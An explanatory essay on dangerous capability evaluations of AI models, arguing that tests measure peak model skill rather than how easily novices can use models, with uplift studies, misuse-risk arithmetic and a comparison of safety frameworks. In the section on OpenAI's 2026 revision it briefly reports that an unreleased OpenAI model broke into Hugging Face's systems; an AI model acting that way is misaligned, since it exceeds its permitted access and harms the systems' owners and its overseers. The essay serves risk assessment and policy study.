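# Measuring accessibility as well as raw skill in dangerous capability evaluations

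## What do dangerous capability tests measure, and what do they leave out?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform or assist tasks that could lead to severe harm. Developers run these tests mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and AI research that a model could carry out without people. Several companies have published safety frameworks with thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. These companies use the evaluations to judge whether a new model has reached a threshold.

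Most of these tests measure raw skill, meaning the best performance skilled testers can get from a model. They reveal much less about accessibility, which is how far people of a given skill, time and budget can obtain a model's help and act on it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticizes developers for rarely measuring how much more harm a person could do with a model than with ordinary tools. Yet many of the worries behind the tests are about what people could do with a model's help. A typical worry, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, is that a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use weapons.

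### Question sets, solo tasks and human trials

The cheapest evaluation is a question set, or benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions with known answers. The model's score is the share it gets right. One widely used set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, covers knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security that might interest a malicious actor. Testers can run it quickly and repeat it on every new model, but it doesn't test whether anyone can use the answers.

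Testers can also give the model a whole task to do alone. In cybersecurity this is often a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. Testers usually put the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task. A model that uses a scaffold to carry out many steps towards a goal by itself is called an agent. These tests measure what the model can do more than what it knows, but the only people involved are the testers who wrote the instructions.

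Human uplift studies test how much an AI model helps the people using it. The organisers randomly assign volunteers to a group with the model or a control group without it, then compare how well the groups do. The control group usually keeps basic internet access, as the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) describes. These studies are slow and expensive, and the organisers have to recruit again to test a newer model. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies and discussed 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. The studies still make the task easier than it would be for a real attacker. The organisers tell participants what the goal is and may supply the laboratory and materials, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that a real attacker would have to manage all of that without the organisers' help.

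Red-teaming also involves people, but they are specialists trying to get harmful output from a model, not a sample of likely users. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises stop once the harmful content appears, so they don't test whether a user could have acted on it.

### A model that knows and a user who does not find out

Medical self-assessment is a harmless example of high raw skill and low accessibility. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults short written scenarios about someone falling ill at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. Doctors had decided the correct answers beforehand. Three groups could each chat with a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control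 group used their usual sources, mostly a search engine or a health website they trusted.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants with a model. The models alone identified the right course of action in 56.3% of cases and participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, with no significant difference between these participants and the control group.

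In the transcripts of conversations with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of cases, well below their rate when working alone, and users included one in their final answers in only about a third of cases. One reason the models did worse is that users left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of what the model needed. Users also had to choose among the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.21 conditions per conversation. About a third of those suggestions were correct, and the users' final lists were hardly more accurate.

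Exam scores did not predict how well users did with the models. In some cases, a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the same conditions. Simulations did not reproduce the participants' results either, since a language model playing the patient named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases.

The 60-point difference can't be assumed to hold for a dangerous task. The models tested date from 2024, and a current one might well ask users better questions. Bean and colleagues leave open whether stronger models would help real users or only do better when tested alone. The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each, so someone with a purpose of their own would probably try harder. The more general finding, that a model's score alone is a poor guide to what its users achieve, has wider support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert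 review, also warns that benchmarks do not reliably predict behaviour in the real world and that judging risk means looking at how different users interact with a system.

### The steps between a model and its user

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a system available, which a developer does by releasing it, and making it accessible, so that people can use it. The paper divides access into three parts. Resourcing covers hardware and money. Technical usability covers the interfaces and the skill a person needs to run the system. Utility covers whether the system's features suit the person, such as whether it works well in their language.

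Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, the numbers that make up the model, so people could download it. But running it on their own machines took at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 in early 2025, not including a server to put them in. Someone who uses a model through a website doesn't need this hardware. An interface, such as a chat window or an app, adds nothing to the model's knowledge, but Solaiman and colleagues note that it can make a model usable by malicious actors with low computer literacy.

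Their scheme goes roughly as far as a person with a suitable, working system in front of them. Getting dangerous help out of it and using that help takes more, and for the purpose of evaluation it is useful to count five steps:

1. Obtaining the model. This may take money, an account, or living in a country where the developer offers it.
2. Operating it. This is trivial in a chat window and hard for a model that the user must install and configure.
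3. Asking the right question. The user has to know which facts matter, and many of the participants in the medical study did not.
4. Judging the answer. A novice, a person with little or no training in the field tested, lacks the knowledge by which an expert would notice a mistake.
5. Acting on it. In a wet laboratory, where people handle biological or chemical materials, this can require tacit knowledge: practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in words.

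Losses at each step multiply. If four out of five people who reach each step get past it, only about a third get through all five (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33). Real attempts don't follow this calculation exactly, because people can go back and ask again. Still, changing a single step can affect how many people get through, even if the model stays the same. Most studies cover few of these steps. Bean and colleagues gave their participants a working chat window and never asked them to go to a hospital, so their result concerns only steps three and four.

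### What a raw-skill test holds fixed

Let S(u, m, i) be the expected score on a task when a user with skill u works with model m through interface i. Each of these three variables can change while the other two stay fixed.

What a user achieves with a chatbot depends on skill at working with AI as well as knowledge of the field. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. Their predictions of the results improved substantially when they gave each person two abilities, one for solving problems alone and one for working with AI. The two were only moderately correlated (0.64 at the highest estimate). Test results from a biologist who has never used a chatbot may therefore not hold for a heavy chatbot user who knows no biology, and vice versa. A practitioner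 interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift in a complete newcomer to generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it.

Users also differ in the resources they already have. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, compares resources such as expertise, money, materials and staff to rungs on a ladder. A model adds rungs, and the same additions may be enough for a state programme to reach its goal but leave a novice far short.

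*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that the trial's voice and video interface was less refined than the public chat products and made some of the volunteers' problems worse. A smoother interface might have produced a different result with the same model.

In a raw-skill test, the testers set u and i as favourably as they can. In symbols, they are trying to find

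R(m) = the maximum of S(u, m, i) over all users u and interfaces i.

Evaluators know what a good answer looks like, write the prompts, build the scaffold, and often use a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions. Getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools or further training, is called elicitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the aim as an upper bound on risk, based on the effort a motivated bad actor would make. The same paper cites a case in which tools and step-by-step reasoning raised results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. A developer who skipped elicitation could release a model far more capable than its scores suggested.

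But R(m) depends on the model alone. Two models with the same R could give a beginner very different amounts of help, and the test would not distinguish them. An evaluation can leave out the user even when its designers start from one. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) works through an example that begins with software developers who have no cybersecurity training and might attack the infrastructure they work on. The example ends with a threshold for the code that the AI system can generate, and no longer measures whether those developers could get that code out of the system and run it.

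Testing is somewhat less extreme in practice than the formula. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match their effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically do, including unsophisticated ones who rely on easily available tools. This does take the user's skill into account, but the tester is still an expert imitating a novice, and it is hard for an expert to act as if they don't know what to ask.

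### The accessibility gap and uplift

The accessibility gap is the model's score on a task when working alone minus the score of novices using the model. Uplift is how much better people perform with the model than similar people do with other available tools. In the medical study, the gap for naming a condition was more than 60 percentage points and the uplift was negative. For choosing a course of action, the gap was more than 12 points and the uplift was close to zero.

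If both use the same tasks, scoring and novices, they add up:

gap + uplift = (model alone) − (novices with other tools).

For a given model and a given group of novices, the right-hand side is fixed, so when a better interface increases uplift, the gap shrinks by the same amount. A more capable model increases the sum of the two, but the raw-skill score doesn't show whether uplift or the gap has grown. A small gap is not alarming in itself, since a model that cannot do the task has no skill for users to miss out on.

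The gap can also be negative, because users sometimes contribute something. Riedl and Weidmann found that GPT-4o answered 71% of their questions correctly alone and that people working with it did better. Their data came from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which had reported the opposite for mathematics, where people with GPT-4o did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. Part of the disagreement may come from how each analysis scored the model alone. In *ChatBench*, the models' solo scores differed from the users' scores by 21 points on average when the models had to answer with a single letter, but by only 10 when they could write freely. Anyone who reports an accessibility gap therefore has to say how they tested the model alone.

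The same experiment shows how comparing models by raw skill can mislead. GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by 25 points when both worked alone, but by less than 10 when people used them. An ordinary person could often answer these multiple-choice questions unaided, but a novice would have less to add on a long technical task.

Uplift also has problems as a measure, and the first is that the term is used inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses. The research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, whereas OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. Vaccaro and colleagues define it as a ratio, the score with AI divided by the score without. The ratio becomes infinite when people score zero without AI, which they treat as a warning flag in itself. Subtracting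 the scores avoids the infinity but treats a rise from 0% to 5% the same as a rise from 50% to 55%, and for a dangerous task the rise from zero may matter more.

The control group's tools also change over time. Search engines now contain AI, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns, so volunteers with "only the internet" may get some of the same help. Measured uplift then shrinks even though the people with the model do no worse. The accessibility gap avoids this problem because it needs no control group, but without one it cannot show whether the model made anyone more capable. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every study include people alone, the model alone, and people with the model, which is enough to calculate both uplift and the accessibility gap.

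## Why might ease of use matter more than peak skill?

Measuring what novices can achieve with a model matters if they could use it to cause severe harm, because novices vastly outnumber experts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills millions is proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to create one. If AI assistants give orders of magnitude more people the skills, the risk rises by orders of magnitude too.

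That short version hides several assumptions. Written out, the argument is:

1. In any dangerous field, few people have expert skill and a great many have little or none.
2. In each of these groups, a small share of people would attempt serious harm.
3. Novices who try almost always fail, and lack of skill is a large part of the reason.
4. A model that is easy to use could raise novices' chance of success, if only slightly.
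5. Because there are so many novices, this slight rise can add more successful attempts than a large rise in the experts' chance.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) attributes a related idea to Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. Few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, but AI could give the skill to those who have the motive.

### The arithmetic

The number of successful attempts to expect in a year is

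expected successes = sum over skill groups of (people) × (attempt rate) × (chance of success),

where the attempt rate is the number of attempts per person per year. The table uses invented numbers, with the same attempt rate in every group: one attempt per million people a year.

| Group | People | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
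| Trained people | 1 million | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Novices | 100 million | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | | 0.021 |

The total is about 0.021 successes a year, or one every 48 years. If a new model doubles the experts' chance to 0.2, the total rises to 0.022. If a model that is easier to use instead raises the novices' chance from 0.0001 to 0.001, the total rises to 0.111, or about one success every nine years, even though 999 out of 1,000 novices still fail.

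This comparison is a little unfair because it sets a tenfold rise against a doubling, but if both groups' chances double, the novices still add ten times as many successes as the experts (0.01 against 0.001). Doubling a group's chance adds as many successes as that group already contributes, so the result depends on which group would account for most successes today. In this example, experts make one attempt a century because there are so few of them. Karnofsky's two groups would hardly overlap even if experts were no less malicious than anyone else.

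The trained people in the middle matter as much as the novices here, because raising their chance from 0.01 to 0.1 would also add 0.09 successes a year. Some of the best-known failed attempts involved such people. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) discusses the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose lead scientist had a PhD in virology, and al-Qaeda, whose lead scientist was a microbiologist specialising in food production. Sandbrink thinks a chatbot's explanations might have helped both. An evaluation that compared only experts with complete beginners would miss people like them, and a raw-skill test is informative mainly about the top row of the table.

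### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

So far every success counts the same, but an expert could probably do far more damage than a novice. Sandbrink separates the number of people who can cause harm from the amount of harm they can cause, and links each to a kind of AI tool. Large language models mainly lower the barriers to misuse, because they make existing knowledge available to people who lack it. Biological design tools, which are trained on biological data and help design proteins and other biological agents, mainly help sophisticated users. They could raise the ceiling of harm by making it possible to create pathogens worse than any in nature. Together, the two kinds of tool would let many more people cause this greater harm.

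To take severity into account, multiply each group's expected successes by the harm per success. Suppose that an expert's success does 1,000 times as much harm as anyone else's, which counts as 1:

| Change | Expected successes a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.021 | 1.02 |
| Experts' chance doubles | 0.022 | 2.02 |
| Novices' chance rises tenfold | 0.111 | 1.11 |

The conclusion reverses because helping experts now adds far more harm, although helping novices still adds far more successes. Novices gain 0.09 successes a year and experts gain 0.001, so the two changes add equal harm when an expert's success is 90 times as harmful as a novice's. The population argument is therefore sound about the number of successes, but comparing harm also requires an estimate of that ratio. For attacks that could kill very large numbers of people, a ratio well above 90 is easy to imagine.

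The ratio also depends on the tools. If the novices' chance rises tenfold and a novice's success becomes as harmful as an expert's, expected harm rises to about 101. Sandbrink warns about this combination, which could come about if a language model let people operate a design tool in ordinary language. Design tools might also lower barriers on their own if their designs worked without laboratory testing. Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative in 2023. The supply of tools has grown since then, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023–2024 as in the previous four years combined. That count doesn't show how many a novice could use, or how many could help with anything dangerous.

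### Who would try

Assuming that experts and novices make attempts at the same rate simplifies the example but is hard to defend. Experts have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice, but knowing that they could succeed may make trying more attractive. Novices may give up on the idea before doing anything that counts as an attempt. Even if successes by either group did equal harm, the result would reverse if novices tried 100 times less often than assumed. Their tenfold improvement would then add only 0.0009 successes a year, slightly less than doubling the experts' chance of success would add.

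Rare intent to cause mass harm does not by itself favour experts over novices. A common objection is that intent is the real bottleneck because hardly anyone wants to cause such harm, and Sandbrink agrees that very few people have the motive for bioterrorism with an engineered pathogen. But if everyone in the example tried a thousand times less often, every total would fall by a factor of a thousand and the comparison between the groups would stay the same. Rare intent does affect whether the whole risk is large enough to justify expensive tests with human volunteers.

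The model could also change attempt rates. Sandbrink points out that if AI makes a laboratory feat look more achievable, more people may try it, and one of them may succeed. Ease of use would then increase both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. If novices made ten times as many attempts and each was ten times as likely to succeed, their expected successes would rise from 0.01 a year to 1. More people might try because the work looked easier even if the model helped them very little, though most of them would then fail.

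Testing a model can't show how many people will try. For this reason Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the assessment of malicious use into three stages:

- Plausibility: can the system do the harmful task at all, even once? Red-teaming is the usual method.
- Performance: how well, reliably, cheaply and easily does it do the task, and is it better than the tools people already have? Researchers can use benchmarks, experiments and cost models.
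- Observed use: do people really use it this way? Investigators look at who they are, what they use it for and how often.

In the formula, plausibility tests show whether anyone's chance of success is above zero, and performance tests help estimate how large that chance is. Only observed use gives direct evidence about attempts. Goldstein and Sastry put ease of use in the performance stage, alongside cost and reliability, because it affects whether a malicious actor would bother with the system. An expensive, finicky system that produces malware no better than what already exists is unlikely to attract many users, even if the misuse is technically feasible. One experiment Goldstein and Sastry suggest, giving an undergraduate a language model and a laboratory, would test accessibility directly.

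Observed use is also an imperfect guide, because people hide malicious use and the cases investigators detect may differ from the ones they miss. Expectations about who will misuse a technology can be badly wrong. According to Goldstein and Sastry, US government analysts in the 1980s feared that publishing the source code for encryption would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to avoid detection. Goldstein and Sastry's framework only covers misuses that somebody has thought to look for, and it deals mainly with people using a system rather than agents acting by themselves.

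### Steps that stay closed

The fourth premise, that an easy-to-use model would raise novices' chance of success, fails if something other than a lack of knowledge stops them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that getting information is typically only an early stage of a biological attack. The attacker also needs materials, equipment and a deep understanding of laboratory work.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the chances of getting through each stage, as with the five steps between a model and its user. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the novices' chance of 0.0001 is the product of a 0.1 chance of getting the information right and a 0.001 chance of managing everything else. Perfect advice would raise the first figure to 1 and the overall chance to 0.001. This is the tenfold rise in the earlier example, and it is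 the most that better advice could achieve. If novices could already find the right information nine times out of ten with a search engine, perfect advice would raise their overall chance by only about 11%. A model can therefore raise novices' chance a lot only if missing information is holding them back now and the model can supply it in a form they can use.

Anterola and colleagues don't find the remaining barriers entirely reassuring. Some stages can be completed by more than one route, so someone who fails by one may succeed by another. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A risk model that treats such a stage as a single obstacle will underestimate the risk. They also argue that laboratory automation and AI guidance are weakening the physical barriers, although none of the work they cite demonstrates a complete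 attack. Many cyberattacks are carried out entirely on computers and face fewer physical barriers, so the population argument is stronger for them.

### How risk models count attackers

Several groups have built quantitative models of misuse with the same terms as the formula, but their assumptions about the number of attackers differ considerably.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) calculate expected damage as the number of attempts by novices, times the average chance of success, times the damage per success. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and a budget under $30,000, and count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. They keep the number of attempts fixed from year to year and treat attempts as independent. The chance of success depends on how much time people are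 willing to spend, and AI affects the risk only by changing how much time the task takes. This captures one part of accessibility well, because if most people would give up after a month, cutting a six-month task to three weeks matters more than cutting a ten-year task to five years. But a fixed number of attempts leaves out people who might try because a tool is easy to use, unless the modeller sets the number high as a precaution. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

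*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model includes the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage done, and AI can change all four terms. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the others. With the AI systems of autumn 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for amateur phishing, as one would expect from the population argument, but the other scenarios showed no consistent pattern of AI helping low-skilled attackers more than high-skilled ones, or the reverse. No single term was the main cause of the increase across the scenarios.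 In the ransomware models, AI increased the number of attackers targeting small firms but hardly changed the number targeting large ones.

These results are weak evidence either way. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The population argument depends on these quantities. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have complete access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, and they base their estimates on benchmark scores. The experts therefore have to guess how much of a model's benchmark performance an amateur could make use of, which is what an accessibility test would measure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

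The cyber model of Anterola and colleagues comes closest to the worked example. It divides attackers into five tiers of sophistication and takes $500 billion a year as the baseline damage from cybercrime without AI. The bottom tier makes 80 million phishing attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success and $10,000 of damage if it succeeds. The top tier makes 12 strategic attacks a year on whole nations, each with the same chance of success but $10 billion of damage if it succeeds. The phishing adds up to $80 billion a year and the strategic attacks to $12 billion. A successful strategic attack does a million times as much damage as a successful phishing attempt, but phishing does more damage in total because there are almost seven million times as many attempts.

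Anterola and colleagues estimate that a publicly available model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of damage a year, about 73% of it from the two least sophisticated tiers of attackers. This supports the population argument less strongly than it appears to, because they say the dominance of these tiers is a modelling choice, not a finding. They chose the numbers in each row to make the rows add up to $500 billion, and they assumed that AI would help the most sophisticated attackers very little.

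The estimate also depends on how the damage is calculated. For phishing, Anterola and colleagues assume 20% more attempts, each with a 12% chance of success, which gives $19.2 billion in additional damage. They leave the success rate of the 80 million existing attempts at 10%. If AI raised that rate to 12% as well, the additional damage from phishing would be $35.2 billion. However, the estimate leaves out AI used for defence, which they believe is most mature against mass, low-skill attacks. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added damage in the two lowest tiers, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion.

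Low-skilled attackers may also be the easiest to keep out. In the same model, restricting access to vetted customers cuts the added damage from $67.9 billion to $0.32 billion, largely because Anterola and colleagues assume that people in the lowest tier would rarely pass the checks. They had no measurements to support that assumption either. They also point out that if AI systems could run whole attacks by themselves, the number of attempts might depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many people want to attack. One person could then launch many attempts, so the number of would-be attackers would no longer be a good guide to risk.

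Anterola and colleagues give no number of attempts for biological attacks. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that there is no record to check an estimate against. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses verbal ratings for catastrophic terrorism instead, and reports low confidence in its judgement that AI could help attackers coordinate. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider estimates of AI risk still too unreliable to determine decisions. They recommend using these estimates to help choose which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards, and then relying mainly on tests of those capabilities. For developers who follow that advice, novices' chances of success will affect decisions only if the capability thresholds refer to what novices can do.

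## Do current safety thresholds already count ease of use?

Current safety thresholds partly count ease of use. Most thresholds for biological and chemical weapons describe a user with little skill or few resources, which covers some of what accessibility means. Thresholds for cyberattacks often don't mention a user. The tests used to apply these thresholds account for ease of use even less, because most of them measure the model alone or the help it gives to experts.

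### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs stronger safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical needs them during development as well.

OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known threats. It defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which excludes complete beginners. The threshold describes uplift over the tools available in 2021. Fixing the date keeps the AI in today's search engines out of the baseline, but makes the threshold hard to test directly because evaluators can't easily give volunteers the internet of 2021.

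*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, finds the framework's High threshold for biology unclear. One gap is that OpenAI gives no figure for how much assistance is "meaningful". If a trial found that novices improved by ten percentage points, OpenAI could still decide either way on whether the model had reached the threshold.

OpenAI considers cost at an earlier stage, when it chooses which dangers to track. It tracks a danger only if people could not already cause the harm with existing tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Cost is not part of the High threshold for biology.

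The other thresholds specify a different user or none. Critical in biology means the model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention. High in cybersecurity means the model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", whoever is using it. For Critical in cybersecurity, which OpenAI applied to its Astra model in September 2026, the model must find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack "given only a high level desired goal". Someone who only has to state a goal needs very little skill, so this last condition includes ease of use, but only at the extreme. It doesn't distinguish a model that an amateur could steer through an attack in an afternoon from one that an expert would need a month to steer.

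The biology thresholds have a similar gap between High and Critical. Once a model reaches High, a later version could become far easier for novices to use without crossing another threshold, because Critical concerns experts and full automation.

OpenAI retests a model after a significant change in how it offers the model, such as releasing the weights or adding "significant new features", if the change makes the earlier assessment out of date. A much simpler interface might qualify, though OpenAI doesn't list one. A lower price probably wouldn't, since OpenAI says that smaller or cheaper versions of a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think their capability has risen significantly. But a cheaper version of the same model may be the change that matters most to someone with little money.

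### What the 2026 revision has changed

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had found that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The changes in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, security, and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). They address what a model might do by itself during training, and the announcement doesn't discuss what a novice could do with a model.

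OpenAI had not finished the work by 28 September, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the new training practices as still in preparation. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the report on capabilities and safety published with the model, still sorted its biology tests into those for High and those for Critical. None of these documents replaces the April 2025 definition of a novice.

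OpenAI considers the number of users when it chooses safeguards. A Japanese summary of its November statement on risk management, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that public release rapidly increases the number and variety of users and brings in people who want to cause harm. OpenAI therefore offers some cybersecurity and life-science capabilities only to vetted specialists. The company restricts access once it considers a model dangerous, but does not count access when deciding whether the model is dangerous.

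### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the EU and NIST

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version in force when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, has a threshold close to OpenAI's. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The next threshold concerns moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams. Neither threshold mentions the interface, the price or the number of users.

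Google DeepMind describes users by their resources. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework refers to a "low-resourced actor" in its threshold for these weapons. Its first cyber threshold required at least a tenfold reduction in the money or resources needed for an attack, which made cost an explicit part of the threshold. The September 2025 version refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm can accommodate the population argument, but estimating it requires more than testing the model.

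The European Union counts users most directly. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that create systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, regardless of how many people use it. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, using criteria in the Act's Annex XIII that include the tools the model can use, its number of registered end-users and its reach among businesses. The Act presumes a high impact on the market at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. These criteria determine which developers have extra duties, but they don't measure whether any of those users could do something dangerous with the model.

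The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they meet those duties, comes closer to counting accessibility. Its description of weapons risks includes significantly lowering "the barriers to entry for malicious actors". It lists access to tools, how developers release the model, the number of users, and the number and ability of potential attackers among the sources of risk that developers should consider. But the Code leaves developers to set their own thresholds. OpenAI covers the EU's rules and a similar Californian law in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

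The American standards agency NIST gives the broadest account of misuse but sets no thresholds. The second public draft of its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (January 2025) offers voluntary guidelines. According to the draft, misuse risk depends partly on attackers' motives, resources and constraints, and on how developers build models into applications. NIST also recognises that a model can enable more people to take part in malicious activity. The word "non-experts" appears only in a footnote, in a definition from an executive order. NIST assigns some responsibility to the companies that build applications, because their design decisions can affect misuse risk. This matters for accessibility because someone else may put a simple interface on a model long after the original developer tested it.

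The table compares how the five treat biological and chemical risks.

| Framework | Who the user is | Interface or tools | Number of users | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novice with a basic relevant background | Major new features can prompt new tests | Only in choosing safeguards | In choosing which dangers to track |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Person with a basic technical background | Not in the threshold | Not in the threshold | Not in the threshold |
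| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Low to medium resourced actor | Not in the threshold | Indirectly, through expected harm | Indirectly, through the actor's resources |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Malicious actors who face lower barriers | Tools count | Counts | Not a separate criterion |
| NIST, January 2025 draft | Non-experts, in a footnote | Applications count | More people able to do harm | Through attackers' resources |

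### The trials behind the decisions

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 drew on the kind of evidence its threshold calls for. In its trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet access, and the other participants also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The control group scored 25% on average and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic reported as 2.53 times the control. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day, scored 1.70 times the control. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4.

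This is evidence about people using a model, but it covers only part of what an attack requires. The participants wrote plans and didn't have to carry them out. Because the safeguards had been removed, the trial also didn't test whether a novice could get past the model's refusals, which may be difficult. In an earlier trial that Anthropic described in March 2025, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but said it could no longer rule this out and added the safeguards as a precaution.

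OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with less direct evidence. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as High capability in biology, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. So both companies first applied the safeguards tied to their novice thresholds without establishing that novices could use the models to do what those thresholds describe.

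Anthropic's later trials tested experts. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, people with PhD-level training in biology scored 1.97 times as well on a virology task with the model as with the internet alone. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which such experts worked on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. The graders did not consider any of the plans fully viable.

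This change makes sense because, once Anthropic had applied its novice safeguards to its most capable models, the open question was whether those models had reached the next threshold, which concerns expert teams. But it means the newer trials can't show whether the models have become easier for novices to use. The experts' score of 0.64 was about 1.7 times their control score, and Opus 4's result was 2.53 times the control score in its trial, but these ratios can't be compared because the two trials used different tasks, models and people.

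OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 compared 50 biology experts with 50 students who had some biology training, scoring their answers about creating a biological threat out of ten. With the model, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, while completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence that experts benefit more, but a better reason not to use a trial with one group to predict how the other will perform.

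### What the newest tests measure

OpenAI's most recent system cards rely heavily on tests of the model alone. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-science model released to vetted users in October, lists eight biology and chemistry tests. Four cover laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and specialist knowledge, and the other four are more specialised research tasks. None of the tests' titles mentions a trial with people.

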